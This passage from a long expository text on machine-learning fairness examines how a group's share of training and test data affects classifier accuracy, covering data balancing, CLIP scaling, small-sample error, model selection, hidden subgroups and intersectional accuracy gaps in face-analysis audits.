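*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers a mathematical explanation for the benefit of discarding data. It studies a classifier whose boundary depends on the most extreme examples in each group. If extreme values are fairly common, a larger group will usually contain more extreme examples than a smaller one, and these can shift the boundary in a way that hurts the smaller group. Cutting the larger group to the size of the smaller one removes this imbalance.

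Later experiments showed that balancing can fail when networks are trained for longer than usual. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the labels and trained without early stopping. On CelebA and CivilComments, showing the rarer label more often or giving it more weight helped at first, but accuracy on the worst-served group then collapsed and ended up no better than without balancing. The researchers attribute the collapse to the network seeing the same few examples, such as blond men, so often that it memorises them.

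Discarding data avoided the collapse but failed on Waterbirds. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to one, so equalising the labels means discarding about 70 percent of the landbirds, including most of the already rare pictures of landbirds on water. LaBonte and colleagues got better results on Waterbirds and CivilComments by discarding only some examples of the more common label and then showing examples of the rarer label more often.

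The two sets of results are compatible. LaBonte and colleagues balanced by label, while the best simple methods in Idrissi and colleagues' earlier study balanced by group. Idrissi and colleagues also used a validation set (data held back for comparing models) with group labels to choose among 50 combinations of settings for each method and to pick the best stopping point. Reweighting worked well under those conditions. When they chose models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Balancing can reduce the need for more data, but developers still need to know some people's groups.

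One form of balancing takes less computation because it changes only a network's last layer. Developers train the network as usual, then reset that layer and retrain it on a separate set of examples. Earlier researchers had reported that this helped small groups even when the separate set was as unbalanced as the original. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no such benefit when the two sets had the same balance of groups. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose sharply when the second set was better balanced than the first and fell when it was less balanced. The method's success thus came mainly from the mix of groups in the second set.

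### Data from the web

Models trained on the web use far more data than any hospital could collect. CLIP models, for instance, learn to match images with captions. They can then classify an image "zero-shot", meaning without further training for the task, by choosing the most suitable of several captions. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" and "abbey", appeared in five large collections of images and captions. They compared these frequencies with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 models that generate images.

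Performance rose by about the same amount each time a concept's frequency was multiplied by a fixed number. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 goldfish images adds ten points of accuracy, the next ten points require another 90,000 images. This is strong evidence that quantity and performance are associated, but the returns diminish steeply. The pattern remained after the researchers removed the 50 million training examples most similar to the test images, and it also appeared in a test on artificial data.

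In this pattern, accuracy on concept g is roughly a + b log n_g, so the gap between two concepts is b log(n_A/n_B). Doubling the whole collection would double both counts, so both accuracies would rise by the same amount. The gap would narrow only as accuracy on the more common concept approached its ceiling. This prediction comes from comparing different concepts, and it might not hold for one concept as a dataset grows. The pattern also describes concepts rather than groups of people, and common concepts may be easier to recognise for other reasons.

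Another web crawl is unlikely to correct the imbalance. Udandarao and colleagues found that most concepts were rare in all the image collections they studied. The same concepts tended to be common in each collection, even though the creators had chosen and filtered the images differently.

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, tested whether balancing the training data reduces bias. They trained over 150 models, most on a billion image-caption pairs each, and measured two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a general preference for one group, such as labelling images "man" more often than "woman" when nothing in them indicates either. Association bias is a link between a group and something else, such as men and a particular occupation. Balancing the data reduced both kinds, whereas training on more data did little to reduce representation bias and training for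 longer increased association bias.

Using balanced data for only the last tenth of training changed representation bias substantially. Association bias instead changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model on balanced data may therefore correct its general preference for one sex but leave many of its stereotypes about occupations.

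Balancing improved image classification but made the models worse at matching images with captions. The researchers explain that balancing removed many pictures of people, which are rare in the classification tests but common in the matching tests. With a newer type of model and better-filtered data, balancing improved both. It also reduced the largest difference between the sexes in associations with occupations, from 38.8 to 29.9 points on one set of faces. That is still a large bias, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing alone is insufficient. Their study measured stereotypes, not accuracy gaps, so it does not show whether balancing makes CLIP equally accurate for women and men.

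### Do scaling laws hold for everyone?

Diaz and Madaio (2023), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, argue that a model can improve on average as its dataset grows without improving for every community. A scaling law predicts a model's performance on a chosen measure, and that measure reflects who supplied the test data and what its designers value. As a system reaches more people, it affects more communities, and it becomes more likely that some of them want different things from it. A higher score may then mean little to those communities, and the system may even have become worse by their standards.

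This goes further than the usual concern about gaps, which assumes that one measure suits every group. Diaz and Madaio cite research in India, where caste and religion shape the harms that algorithms cause, but common fairness measures come from American law and Western philosophy. They also point out that some communities, such as people who rely on radio or speak a language with little written material, hardly appear in web text. Enlarging a web crawl may add few examples from these people, so their share of the data could shrink. The argument is conceptual, and Diaz and Madaio do not test a model whose quality fell for a particular community as its dataset grew.

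In experiments from 2020 to 2023, models became worse at individual languages as developers added more of them, an effect called the "curse of multilinguality". The usual explanation is that languages compete for a model's limited capacity, as Dai and Zheng proposed for domains of text. Performance tends to fall most for languages with little data. Adding text in one language can then reduce performance in another whose count has not changed. This is one of the clearest ways a group's share could matter separately from its count, although the effect should be weaker in a larger model.

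### The costs of targeted collection

Collecting data only from the worse-served group also places the whole burden on that group. To have as many photographs of B as of A, the hospital would need 800 more, all from patients in group B. *Representation Matters* cites concerns that targeted collection can subject people to undue surveillance or bypass their consent. It also notes that more data are unlikely to solve a problem that comes from measuring the wrong thing.

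The people who supply the data may not benefit from it. Quartz pointed out that more accurate face analysis could worsen discrimination, because a program that identifies people more reliably can also be used to deny them services. A person might reasonably refuse to supply photographs for a system that the police will use against their community.

Leaving a group out of the data can also harm its members. Police may wrongly arrest people whom face recognition identifies poorly, and a hospital may miss diseases in patients for whom its classifier works poorly. Researchers may also miss these harms, because they can't reliably measure errors on a group that is almost absent from the data, as with non-Western migrants in the Lifelines study. This argument for collecting data is strongest when an organisation will use the system on the group anyway. If it is still deciding whether to use the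 system, it could protect people's privacy and spare them the errors by not using it on them.

Even balancing existing data can intrude on privacy, because developers need to know who belongs to which group. LaBonte and colleagues note that group labels are often unavailable because of cost, privacy or fairness. Last-layer retraining reduces the problem, since developers need labels only for the separate set. Developers can also estimate people's groups from other information instead of asking them, but the estimates can be wrong, and people may object to an organisation guessing their race or religion without their knowledge.

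## What does a group's share of the test data do?

A group's share of the test data has no effect on how well a finished classifier works for that group, except in face identification, where accuracy depends partly on who is in the gallery being searched. But the share does change the overall score and how precisely an auditor can measure accuracy for each group. It can also affect people indirectly by changing which model a developer releases.

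### Aggregate accuracy as a weighted average

As a formula, aggregate accuracy is

Acc = Σ α_g × Acc_g

Suppose the hospital has to choose between two models. Model X is 98 percent accurate on group A and 70 percent on group B. Model Y is 96 percent accurate on A and 90 percent on B.

| Test set | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 95% A, 5% B | 96.6% | 95.7% |
| 70% A, 30% B | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 84.0% | 93.0% |

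With the first test set, the hospital would choose X, which makes three times as many errors on B as Y does. X is 2 points better on A and 20 points worse on B, so its aggregate accuracy is higher whenever B makes up less than about 9 percent of the test set.

Each score is correct for a population with the same mix of groups as the test set. If 30 percent of the hospital's patients belong to B, the second row applies, and the hospital can calculate it from the group accuracies without collecting more photographs. If only 5 percent of its patients belong to B, X makes fewer errors in total. Whether that justifies a 30 percent error rate for B is an ethical question that can't be settled by comparing averages.

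The mix of groups in a test set can greatly change a real product's score. In Buolamwini's thesis, IBM's program was 88.1 percent accurate on the parliament portraits. With the same accuracy on each skin type, it would have scored 94.8 percent on a test set with Adience's much smaller share of darker-skinned people, with less than half the error rate.

### Sampling error in small groups

A test set is a sample, so the accuracy measured on it differs somewhat from the true accuracy. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n_g) on either side of the measured value, where p is the accuracy and n_g is the number of test examples from the group. At 90 percent accuracy, the interval is about ±8 points with 50 examples and ±1.3 points with 2,000. Halving the interval takes four times as many examples. The group's share matters only because it determines n_g in a test set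 of fixed size.

Suppose the test set has 2,000 photographs of A and 50 of B. If the classifier's true accuracy is 90 percent on A and 85 percent on B, a standard significance test will detect the gap only about one time in five. If the true accuracy is 90 percent on both, the measured accuracies will still differ by five points or more about a quarter of the time. The problem is worse for sensitivity, which depends only on the patients who are ill. If 5 of the 50 photographs of B show malignant lesions, each one the classifier misses lowers its measured sensitivity for B by 20 points.

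Dividing the same 2,050 photographs equally between the groups would reduce the uncertainty in the gap from about ±8.4 to ±2.6 points. The hospital could still estimate accuracy for its whole patient population by weighting the two results by each group's share of patients. The best mix of groups for testing can therefore differ from the best mix for training.

Comparing many small groups can also make a gap appear by chance. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90 percent for each of 20 groups and the auditor tests 50 people from each, the lowest score will typically be about 82 percent. Reporting only that group's score would wrongly suggest that the classifier works much worse for it.

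The parliament portraits show how fragile such results can be. Microsoft's program usually did worse on women, but it mislabelled 19.2 percent of the Rwandan men and 15.9 percent of the Rwandan women. These percentages match 5 of 26 men and 7 of 44 women. With one fewer mistake on the men, the program would have appeared slightly better on men than on women.

Buolamwini proposed testing at least 500 people from each group. At 90 percent accuracy, this would give an interval of ±2.6 points for one group and ±3.7 points for the difference between two. Covering every combination of eight age bands, four skin types and two sexes would take 32,000 people.

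When that many people aren't available, evaluators often leave small groups out or merge them into a category such as "other", according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024). The paper instead estimates all the groups' scores together, so that results from larger groups inform the estimates for smaller ones. It reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 people. *SureMap* (2024) also combines information across groups. On two datasets, its estimates were significantly more accurate than separate estimates for each group, and it helped most where data were scarce. But if a small group is unlike all the others, combining information may hide the problem the auditor is looking for.

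*meval* (2025), a software toolbox, gives a confidence interval with every result and lets the auditor set a minimum group size. A high minimum prevents many false alarms but leaves the smallest groups unexamined.

### Choosing a model by its average score

Developers usually train many versions of a model with different settings, then keep the one that does best on a validation set. The measure they use to choose it can matter a great deal for small groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021) compares versions chosen by average accuracy with versions chosen by accuracy on the worst-served group, with the same training data in both cases. The table gives accuracy on the worst-served group in the bird and hair-colour tasks that Idrissi and colleagues also used.

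| Training method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

All three methods try to improve accuracy on the worst-served group without knowing who belongs to which group. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a network briefly, finds the training examples that network misclassifies, and trains a second network on data where those examples appear more often. Selecting models by average accuracy undid most of the benefit, because it typically favoured longer training and weaker regularisation. *Change is Hard* (2023) cites an earlier study in which selecting by average accuracy also lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 20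 percent.

The validation set did not have to be large. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice did as well with 119 validation photographs as with the full set. With half that number, however, its accuracy on the worst-served group fell to 76 percent.

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) made the rare combinations of bird and background more common in the Waterbirds validation set, which they used to choose between snapshots of a network saved during training. With ordinary training and selection by average accuracy, accuracy on the worst-served group fell from 63.3 to 60.7 percent. With a method that selected snapshots by accuracy on the worst-served of several estimated groups, it rose from 76.2 to 83.3 percent. In this experiment, a larger share of the validation data helped only when the researchers also measured accuracy on groups separately.

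When a developer selects a model by its performance on the worst-served group, sampling error can mislead them about which model is best for that group. In simulations reported in *ShakyPrepend* (2026), selecting this way helped the worst-served group when there were 26,000 training examples. With 260, it was unreliable, and for one method it left that group worse off than selecting by average performance. For datasets with many groups, *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) suggests selecting by average accuracy on the three worst-served groups, which produced higher accuracy on the very worst one than selecting by that group alone.

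### Do popular benchmarks steer developers?

Benchmarks could influence model selection across a whole field. If popular benchmarks contain few members of a group, developers who compete for high scores may adopt methods that work badly for that group. Showing that this happens requires evidence that such methods score higher than alternatives on these benchmarks and that developers adopt them for that reason.

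The evidence for the first part is good. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) compared image-and-text models trained only on pictures with English captions, which is common practice, with models trained on pictures with captions from all languages, translated into English. Each model was trained on 10 billion examples. ImageNet is a standard test of object recognition whose photographs come mostly from a few Western countries. Dollar Street shows household items from 63 countries and records each household's income.

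| Test | English captions only | All captions, translated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| Dollar Street, accuracy | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks around the world, accuracy | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Dollar Street, gap between richest and poorest households | 32.5 points | 27.4 points |

A developer who looked only at ImageNet scores would keep the English filter, even though it lowers accuracy on landmarks by almost six points and widens the gap between rich and poor households. Training on the worldwide data first and then briefly on English captions reduced this trade-off, raising accuracy on landmarks to over 45.5 percent without lowering the ImageNet score.

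Popular benchmarks can also mislead developers about how much data to collect. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found that scores on many Western-centred benchmarks had largely stopped improving at 100 billion examples, while scores on tests of cultural diversity improved more. Filtering the data for quality, which usually raises benchmark scores, could reduce the data's cultural diversity.

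The evidence that developers respond to benchmarks in this way is weaker. Pouget and colleagues call it unsurprising that filtering for English captions became standard, because it improves results on prominent benchmarks, but they did not investigate developers' reasons. A team might also use English captions because its customers speak English.

Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) compared 98 models in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* As ImageNet accuracy rose, accuracy on Dollar Street improved almost twice as fast for European households as for African ones, and the gap between them more than tripled from the weakest models to the best. This fits the idea that developers have been optimising for the wrong test, but a weak model that does badly on both regions also can't have a large gap between them. On GeoDE, another worldwide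 collection of household objects, accuracy for the two regions improved at much more similar rates. The models also differed in design and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the benchmark's influence.

Companies improved their classifiers after the *Gender Shades* audit, which suggests that a new benchmark can change what companies do, although public criticism may have mattered as much as the benchmark.

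### Groups that nobody labelled

Disaggregated evaluation requires knowing which groups to compare. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes how a model can do well overall but fail on an important group that has no label. A "lung cancer" label, for instance, covers several kinds of tumour that look different, and a model may miss one kind. The paper reports performance differences of up to 20 percent on clinically important subsets. Researchers can look for such groups by labelling the data in more detail, examining the model's errors, or clustering the images with an algorithm.

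Sohoni and colleagues give an example from the ISIC skin lesion dataset. Nearly half of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. The network's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 for images without patches, and 0.875 for the harder cases where doctors had needed a biopsy. A hospital that saw only the overall AUC would overestimate the network's performance on the lesions where its doctors most need help.

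They identify two causes of these gaps. Some hidden groups are inherently harder to classify because they resemble examples with a different label, and even the best possible model can't eliminate this problem. Others are rare, so ordinary training gives them little weight. Knowing which examples belong to these rare groups can help.

Their method is designed to infer the missing group labels from the network's representations of the images. If the network represented two kinds of benign lesion identically, it would classify them equally well. A large accuracy gap therefore means that it represents them at least somewhat differently, so a clustering algorithm may be able to separate them. The method clusters the representations within each class, then trains a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

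This raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 63.3 to 76.2 percent on Waterbirds and from 40.3 to 53.7 percent on CelebA, but it did not help noticeably with skin lesions. Group DRO with the true group labels reached 89.3 percent on CelebA. The clusters were more useful for detecting poor performance on a group. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network was 97.3 percent accurate overall but only 76.8 percent accurate on the worst cluster. That gap is large enough to reveal a serious problem, although the network did even worse on the true worst group.

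Later research has applied clustering to large medical datasets. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, accuracy in detecting enlarged hearts ranged from 80 to 94 percent across groups defined by recorded information, such as age, race and type of X-ray. It ranged from 61 to 92 percent across clusters found by an algorithm.

The clustering method may account for part of that wider range. It forms clusters partly from the classifier's predictions, so it can group X-rays mainly because the classifier labelled them positive. This seems to have happened with the least accurate cluster, which the researchers could not link to any recorded characteristic of the patients or images.

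Other clusters were easier to interpret. In one where men with a high body mass index were overrepresented, the classifier found only about 10 percent of the enlarged hearts. The paper recommends that doctors check such patients themselves. Another cluster contained many patients with pacemakers. Training with group DRO to protect that cluster raised balanced accuracy on pacemaker patients from 70.0 to 73.2 percent, but the test included only 200 images, so the improvement could be due to chance.

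Clustering results can vary with the random starting point, so *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) averages over several runs. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as how a technician took an X-ray. If a network's representation leaves out that variation, clustering may miss the failures it causes. The study of enlarged hearts reduced this risk by using representations from a separate, general-purpose network, and its clusters were most strongly associated with how the X-rays were taken.

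Missing records are still a common obstacle. According to a review cited in the study of enlarged hearts, fewer than 4 percent of AI medical devices approved in the United States come with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19 percent come with information on age groups. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes another method for finding groups when records are incomplete.

### When is an unequal score a flaw?

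Even with large samples and correct group labels, an accuracy gap can be hard to interpret. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, argue that evaluating a system separately for each group looks simple but involves many choices, some of which affect the results. Pfohl and colleagues add that the scores depend on how the groups differ and how people ended up in the data.

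A classifier can score equally well on two groups in a test set and still work less well for one of them in practice. Suppose it detects 95 percent of advanced malignant lesions and 70 percent of early ones in both groups, A and B. In the test set, 80 percent of each group's malignant lesions are advanced, so the classifier's sensitivity is 90 percent for both. But suppose patients in B seldom get their early lesions photographed, and only 40 percent of all malignant lesions in B are advanced. If the hospital starts screening everyone, the classifier's sensitivity for B will be 80 percent. The hospital can't learn this from the test photographs alone, because they don't show how many early lesions were never photographed.

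Groups can also have equal scores and still be treated unfairly if the labels are wrong, as when a program predicts health costs instead of health needs.

Unequal scores don't always indicate a flawed model. Suppose a classifier is right about 95 percent of ordinary lesions and 50 percent of ambiguous ones, whichever group the patient belongs to. If 20 percent of group A's lesions and 40 percent of group B's are ambiguous, the classifier's accuracy is 86 percent on A and 77 percent on B. A difference in base rates can produce a similar gap.

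Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding what they call controlled evaluation to the usual scores. The auditor gives more weight to patients who resemble those in group B, so that the weighted population has the same mix of lesions as B, then compares the model's accuracy on that population with its accuracy on B. In the example, both accuracies would be 77 percent, so the mix of lesions accounts for the gap. The auditor has to choose what to control for, such as the patients' characteristics, the base rate or the model's risk scores, based on why the groups differ.

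They tried this on US census data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Differences in the recorded characteristics, such as those used to make the prediction, explained much of the variation in performance when predicting high incomes, but generally not when predicting who had public health insurance. Adding race or ethnicity to the model's inputs also improved its insurance predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the link between the other characteristics and insurance differed between groups.

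Controlled evaluation can also hide a problem that the hospital could fix. Suppose the lesions that the classifier gets wrong half the time are a type common in group B and rare in the training set, rather than ambiguous. The classifier does equally badly on them in both groups, so the controlled comparison still shows no gap. More training photographs of B would include more of these lesions and could help the classifier recognise them.

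## Why can gaps appear only where attributes combine?

A classifier can work almost as well for lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men as for lighter-skinned men, but badly for darker-skinned women. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described a similar problem in American law in 1989 and coined the term "intersectionality". In one case she analysed, a judge rejected Black women's claim of sex discrimination because the way their employer treated them did not show that it discriminated against women in general. Buolamwini applied the idea to face-analysis software by measuring accuracy for each combination of sex and skin type.

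### Small separate losses and a large combined one

The table gives the accuracy of Microsoft's program in the 2017 thesis.

| | Lighter-skinned | Darker-skinned | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 99.74% | 98.32% | 99.13% |
| Women | 98.25% | 80.36% | 89.46% |
| All | 99.11% | 89.69% | 94.78% |

Accuracy was 99.74 percent for lighter-skinned men, 1.42 points lower for darker-skinned men, and 1.49 points lower for lighter-skinned women. If these two losses added up, accuracy for darker-skinned women would be about 96.8 percent. The actual figure was about 16 points lower, a departure from the sum that statisticians call an interaction.

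The figures for all women and for all darker faces both understate the problem, because each averages darker-skinned women with a group on which the program did well. Darker-skinned women were 22 percent of the people in the benchmark but accounted for 83 percent of the program's errors. An auditor who required 80 percent accuracy and checked only skin type would pass Face++, which was right about 83.5 percent of darker faces and 95.2 percent of lighter ones, even though it was right about only 66.4 percent of darker-skinned women.

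The pattern was even clearer among the South African members of parliament. Microsoft's program made no errors on the 192 darker-skinned men, 64 lighter-skinned men or 24 lighter-skinned women, but it mislabelled 23.4 percent of the 157 darker-skinned women. But with only 24 lighter-skinned women in the sample, a true error rate of up to about 12 percent for that group could have gone undetected.

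The same calculation for all four programs gives a less uniform picture.

| Program | Accuracy on darker-skinned women if losses added up | Actual accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 96.8% | 80.4% | −16.5 points |
| IBM | 82.8% | 65.6% | −17.2 points |
| Face++ | 90.5% | 66.4% | −24.1 points |
| Adience classifier | 41.6% | 63.2% | +21.6 points |

The Adience classifier did so badly on both lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men that adding the two losses predicts worse-than-chance results for darker-skinned women. Its error rate was highest for that group, but far lower than the sum predicts. The size of an interaction also depends on the labels. With the skin types and error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru published in 2018, Microsoft's shortfall is 13 points instead of 16.

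A classification threshold can produce part of an interaction. Suppose that each group's scores follow a bell curve, and that darker skin and being a woman each move the curve a fixed distance towards the threshold. The tail of a bell curve is thin, so either shift alone pushes few faces across the threshold, while both together push many more. With shifts that fit Microsoft's results for the other three groups, this model predicts an error rate of about 7.5 percent on darker-skinned women. Adding the separate effects of skin type and gender on the error rate predicts only 3.2 percent. The actual rate was 19.6 percent.

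Another possible cause is an unrecorded attribute that matters for only one sex. Styles of gender presentation, which Buolamwini and Gebru suggest as a cause, would be an example. Suppose a program mislabels 40 percent of short-haired women and nobody else. If half of the darker-skinned women and 2 percent of the lighter-skinned women had short hair, the program would mislabel 20 percent of the darker-skinned women and under 1 percent of the lighter-skinned women. It would make no errors on men, because short hair would count toward the correct label.

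### Were darker-skinned women too rare?

IJB-A, the government benchmark, was 24.6 percent female and 20.4 percent darker-skinned. If sex and skin type were unrelated in it, darker-skinned women would make up 5.0 percent of the people, and they actually made up 4.4 percent. In Adience, the expected share was 7.2 percent and the actual share was 7.4 percent. Darker-skinned women were therefore about as rare as expected from the separate shares of women and darker-skinned people, so their extra errors were not matched by extra scarcity.

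Their small share could still have done disproportionate harm, since error falls fastest when examples are few. But the learning curve would have to be extremely steep. Lighter-skinned women outnumbered darker-skinned women in IJB-A by 4.6 to one. Suppose a program trained on that mix had an error on each group inversely proportional to the square root of the group's count (an exponent of 0.5). If it mislabelled 1.75 percent of lighter-skinned women, as Microsoft's did, it would mislabel about 3.8 percent of darker-skinned women. Reaching 19.6 percent would take about 126 lighter-skinned women for every darker-skinned one. Reaching it with IJB-A's mix would take an exponent of about 1.6, three times the largest own-group exponent that *Representation Matters* fitted to its five datasets.

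But IJB-A was a benchmark, and Microsoft's undisclosed training data may have been much more skewed. The calculation makes rarity alone an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

The Adience classifier, which very probably did learn from Adience, gives a more direct comparison. The imbalance in share between lighter- and darker-skinned people was nearly the same for men and women, but the accuracy gap was much larger among men. Lighter-skinned men had 6.5 times the share of the data that darker-skinned men had, and the classifier was 27 percentage points more accurate on them. Among women, the lighter-skinned group's share was six times as large, and the accuracy gap was 5 points.

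### Running out of people

Each additional attribute multiplies the number of groups. Buolamwini counted nine age bands, six skin types and two sexes, which make 108 groups. Testing 500 people from each would require 54,000 in total, more than 40 times as many as the parliament benchmark contains. Dividing these groups by five ancestral regions would make 540 groups and require 270,000 people.

People in ordinary datasets are spread very unevenly across these groups, so a dataset can have plenty of people for each attribute and still have almost nobody from some combinations. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* describes a test set of 5,000 patients with diabetes that includes 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Sex, age and ethnicity together divide the patients into 32 groups, of which 8 have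 fewer than 10 patients and nearly half have fewer than 25.

### Fair on each attribute, unfair on the combination

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example of what single-attribute tests can miss. In a loan version of the example, a classifier approves every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. The table shows the approval rates if the four groups are the same size.

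| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The approval rate is 50 percent for each sex and each race, so an auditor who checks sex and race separately will find nothing wrong. The same could happen with accuracy if the classifier were right about Black men and white women and wrong about everyone else. Kearns and colleagues call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can also happen by accident. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments from 2019 in which common methods for making classifiers fairer, including reweighting, often met their targets for single attributes but substantially missed them for combinations.

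An auditor can't demand equal treatment for every possible group, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of the people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups defined by fairly simple rules, such as "Black, female and over 60". Even these can be too many to check one by one, since 20 yes-or-no attributes have over a million combinations.

Their solution is to train a second model, the auditor, to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If it succeeds, the people it singles out are a group that the classifier treats differently. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated group is as hard as a learning problem with no known fast solution in the worst case. In practice, though, common learning algorithms often solve such problems well enough. To make the classifier fairer, they repeatedly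 use the auditor to find a badly treated group and retrain the classifier with a penalty for treating that group differently.

They tested the method on records of 1,994 American communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. The groups were defined by 18 attributes, mostly about race. Unfairness was the difference between a group's false positive rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the group's size. The classifiers ranged from 12 percent error with an unfairness of 0.025 to 21 percent error with none. Predicting low crime everywhere would have given 30 percent error. An unfairness of 0.025 could mean a 25-point difference in false positive rate for a set of low-crime communities that makes up a tenth of the data. The classifiers were tested on the same communities they were trained on, so these results don't show how fair they would be on new ones.

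Multiplying by size also gives small groups little weight. A 30-point gap for 1 percent of the population scores 0.003, less than a one-point gap for half the population, which scores 0.005. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, object that this gives the least weight to the under-represented groups that should arguably matter most. But the weighting also keeps the auditor from pursuing chance differences among a handful of people.

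Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed independently in 2017, applies a similar idea to risk scores. A score is calibrated if, for example, 20 percent of the patients with a predicted risk of 20 percent have the disease. Suppose the true rate among those patients is 25 percent for lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women, and 15 percent for lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men. If the four groups are equally large, the score is correct on average for each sex and each skin type but wrong for every combination. Multicalibration requires scores to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection of overlapping groups. The classifier can still be less accurate for some groups, because their outcomes may be harder to predict.

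### Estimating accuracy for very small groups

The structured regression method estimates all the groups' accuracies together. It treats each group's accuracy as the sum of an overall level, a contribution from each attribute, and a contribution from each combination of attributes. It penalises large contributions, so a combination's contribution stays near zero unless the data strongly support it. With enough people in every group, the method can exactly reproduce the accuracies calculated separately for each group.

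The method can hide a real interaction when a group is small. Suppose a simplified version, applied to Microsoft's results, gives the accuracy predicted by adding the losses, 96.8 percent, as much weight as 50 test photographs. With the benchmark's 281 darker-skinned women, the estimate would be about 83 percent, close to the measured 80.4. With only 22, the number in IJB-A, it would typically be about 92 percent, which would make a serious failure look modest.

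The method helps most when there is no interaction and does most harm when there is a large one, and the auditor doesn't know which is the case. If the true accuracy were 96.8 percent, a separate estimate from 22 people would typically be off by 3.7 points and the combined estimate by only 1.1. If it were 80.4 percent, the separate estimate would be off by 8.5 points and the combined one by almost 12. The method's developers recommend testing whether the combination terms improve the fit, but with so few people the test may miss an interaction. An auditor can reduce the risk by publishing the separate accuracy and the group's size next to the combined estimate.

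*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) uses synthetic test data instead to evaluate groups with too few real people. On census records, requiring at least 100 real people per group left many combinations of attributes without a result. Estimates from synthetic data were closer to the reference values and correctly identified the groups on which the model did worst. But a generator trained on few members of a group has little data from which to produce realistic ones, so synthetic data could also hide an interaction.

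In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show that chance differences between small groups make many common measures of inequality too high, and propose a corrected measure of the variance. On one real dataset, differences between groups were statistically significant by the usual measures but not by the corrected one.

### When does a combined group need its own data?

If a model can learn about Black women from data on Black men and white women, a small share of Black women in the training data may do little harm. Wang and colleagues tested this on 2018 census records from California. They trained a neural network on one group at a time, using the same number of people each time, and measured its AUC on Black women.

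| Prediction | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Public health insurance | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Journey to work over 20 minutes | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

For income, it made almost no difference whose data the network learned from. For the other two tasks, Black women's own data worked best, although the lead for insurance was within the margin of error.

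The researchers then trained the network on the best mixture of Black men and white women, and replaced some of them with Black women while keeping the total fixed. For insurance, this hardly improved the AUC on Black women, so training on the two related groups had been nearly enough. For journeys to work, the AUC rose, which suggests a pattern specific to Black women. The results were somewhat noisy, but they show that a combined group's share of the data can matter for one task and not for another, even with the same people and the same kind of network.

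It is also unclear how finely developers should divide people during training. Wang and colleagues trained several learning methods on the same records, with Asian and Pacific Islander people labelled as one group, two groups or more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian. They always measured gaps between the smallest groups, and the finest labels did not always produce the smallest gaps. In predicting journeys to work, Kearns and colleagues' method did best with only two groups, leaving a gap of 3 points in true positive rates. A model may memorise individuals when groups are very small, and some groups may be similar enough for their data to be pooled.

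Wang and colleagues generally recommend testing on the finest groups available and reporting error bars. They also warn against reporting only the largest gap between groups. True positive rates of 10, 20 and 80 percent have the same largest gap as rates of 10, 60 and 80 percent, although the middle group fares far worse in the first case. In their income task, one method cut the largest gap among Black women, Black men, white women and white men from 13.9 to 2.8 points, but the group with the fewest high earners still ranked below the group with the most.

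### Photographs from 1,234 groups

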